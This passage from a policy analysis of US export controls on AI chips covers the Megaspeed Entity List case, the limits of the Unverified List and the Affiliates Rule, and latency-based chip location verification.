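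The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after the trade truce with China. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. BIS will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemakings, so the rule may be different if it returns.

The Affiliates Rule does not cover the UVL, so a seller does not need a UVL statement from a listed company's subsidiary, even a wholly owned one. A seller does not need one from a sister company either, and extending the rule to the UVL would do little to change that, because restrictions pass from an owner to the companies it owns. Suppose one person in Hong Kong owns two trading companies, and BIS lists one of them. The listed company owns no part of the other, so the other would remain outside the extended rule unless BIS had also listed their owner.

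Extending the rule to the UVL would therefore mostly affect the wrong companies. A large university or manufacturer waiting for its government to allow a visit may have dozens of subsidiaries, all of which would face new paperwork. The owner of two front companies could avoid the rule by holding the shares personally. Asking buyers to name their ultimate owners in the UVL statement would be less of a burden and would help BIS find sister companies it should check.

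### Megaspeed and the Entity List

In November 2026, BIS added a much larger buyer in a transit hub to the Entity List: Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company known as 7Road International until March 2023. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). That is about 35 times the value of the goods that BIS linked to the 16 addresses.

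The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published their account of the case in a joint statement in mid-November:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as its chief executive.
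- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). BIS filed the rule adding it on November 23, about 17 months after the check.

Press accounts of those 17 months are more critical of Commerce than the official one. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) summarizes reports that Commerce paused its investigation or handed it over after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, and that it delayed the listing. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Commerce officials denied that senior staff had interfered. The joint statement treats the transfer to the Justice Department as the next step after the check, but it does not explain the delay in listing. Secrecy seems a weak explanation,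 because Megaspeed had known since June 2025 that BIS was investigating.

#### The seven listings

BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. They were Megaspeed; its parent company, Swiftdata; four companies that Liang describes as its subsidiaries (MSFusion, Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand)); and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

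The stated reason was a "significant risk" that the seven are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips and servers to unauthorized uses or users. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS did not say any of the seven had diverted a chip. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way on November 23 can continue on the old terms if they arrive by December 23.

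Megaspeed did not answer Liang's questions about the listing. It had earlier denied wrongdoing and said it complied with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). On November 12 it announced it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. It also said Huang had left the company in August 2025. An independent count could be valuable evidence if the law firm compares serial numbers with the manufacturers' records and gives BIS the results, but Megaspeed is paying for the review.

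Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and promised to challenge it, according to the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The same article relays a report that Malaysia's trade ministry recognizes only MSFusion and Speedmatrix as Malaysian and has no record of PT Megaspeed operating in a Malaysian data center. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, which may explain the disagreement.

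#### Would the Unverified List have worked better?

BIS could have put Megaspeed on the UVL in the summer of 2025 only if the end-use check had failed, and BIS has not published the result. If the company could not account for its chips, a UVL entry would have warned every seller more than a year earlier, without a committee vote. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but other companies that sell servers with Nvidia chips cannot see Nvidia's internal list.

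The UVL would have been at best a stopgap, though, because a UVL statement is a small obstacle to a buyer with billions of dollars to spend. The Entity List also affects the hardware that Megaspeed already has, because suppliers need a license for spare parts and for transfers of the machines to Megaspeed's listed affiliates. BIS would have needed a separate failed check on each affiliate to put it on the UVL, whereas the committee could add the whole group to the Entity List at once.

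The group also shows the limits of the other methods. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing Swiftdata alone would have covered Megaspeed, which Swiftdata owns outright, and any subsidiary at least half owned by Megaspeed, but it would not have covered Apex.

An address listing would have covered only part of the group. 日本時事新聞 found that PT Megaspeed and Speedmatrix share three addresses in Malaysia, including unit B0342 in a commercial complex in Johor. A listing for that unit would have missed MSFusion, which has an address at unit B0341 in the same complex.

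Swiftdata would have been a more natural candidate for the UVL. It changed its registered address in April 2026, and reporters from Liang's newspaper who visited in November found an interior design firm there. That alone does not show that Swiftdata is a sham, since a holding company may have no staff of its own. But if a BIS officer trying to inspect goods had found the same thing, BIS would have had a standard ground for adding Swiftdata to the UVL.

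### Checking the chips instead of the buyer

All of these measures depend on names or places that a buyer can change. Another approach is to have the chip itself provide evidence of its location. A location check could show whether the goods are still in the country, which end-use checks often fail to establish, but it cannot establish a buyer's bona fides.

The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies that particular chip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the server, because the signal travels both ways.

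Suppose the server is in Singapore and the missing machines should be in Johor. A reply after 5 milliseconds would put a chip within 750 kilometers of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A buyer could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the secret key or finding a flaw in the system. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore would not help, because the signal would still have to travel to the chip and back.

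A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in China. A slow or missing reply proves little, because the network may be congested or the operator may keep the machines offline for ordinary security reasons. The method is also too imprecise near China's border, such as in northern Laos. But BIS could use a missed reply to decide which buyer to visit first, which would be much better than searching year-old shipping records by hand.

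Like an ordinary visit, the method cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. A dishonest buyer could also remove or disable the software on chips without the check built into their hardware. The method would do little about the many chips already sold, unless their makers can add it through an update.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips covered by the controls, and sellers would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Neither version had become law by the end of 2025. The bill's status may have changed since then, so an official would need to confirm it before relying on the bill. Even if the bill is enacted, the requirement would begin only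 some months later.

Nvidia has opposed compulsory tracking features, partly because it fears they would create security weaknesses and drive away customers. Chinese regulators gave that concern some support in July 2025, when they summoned the company over alleged tracking risks in its H20 chip. But in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. Tracking therefore seems technically workable, though software that an honest customer chooses to install is much easier to build than a check that can resist a dishonest one.

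BIS may not have to wait for Congress, because it can attach conditions to export licenses, and most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore now require a license. BIS could presumably approve some of these sales on condition that the buyer runs location software and the seller reports any chip that stops responding. This would be most useful for small, genuine data centers that BIS has no time to visit.

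### Which measure suits which buyer

The right choice depends mainly on why BIS cannot verify the buyer. A company that has vanished may lose nothing by being listed, so officials should spend more effort on the goods, the forwarder and any company that replaces it than on the vanished company itself. Timing also matters, because a listing can affect only a company's future purchases.

An evasive company is a better target for the Entity List, because its conduct is the evidence. The official should record each missed appointment and contradictory answer. BIS does not have to put such a company on the UVL first.

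When a government blocks an end-use check, BIS can still refuse a license for advanced chips because it cannot verify where they will go. It can wait until the two 60-day periods have passed before adding the buyer to the Entity List.

A genuine company that nobody has visited does not belong on any list, and BIS has no ground to add it to the Unverified List until a check has failed.

| Buyer | First step | If more chips are about to ship | Later measure |
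|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished: nobody can find the company | Put it on the UVL and the watch list; trace the goods through the seller and the forwarder | Send letters to the likely sellers | An Entity List entry for the address or the forwarder, if there is evidence of diversion |
| Evasive: the company stalls, lies or refuses access | Nominate it for the Entity List for obstructing the check | Send letters; seek a temporary denial order if a violation is imminent | Extend the denial order to connected companies, or add them to the Entity List on their own facts |
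| Blocked: the government does not allow the visit | Put it on the UVL if the check has not happened within 60 days | Refuse or restrict licenses for advanced chips; send letters for other goods only if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion | An Entity List entry if the government keeps blocking the check, preferably with case-by-case license review |
| Genuine but unvisited: the company seems sound and BIS has not yet tried to check it | Schedule a check and get the serial numbers from the seller | Make a pre-license check if the sale needs a license; consider location software as a license condition | None if the check is favorable; otherwise, treat it as one of the other three |
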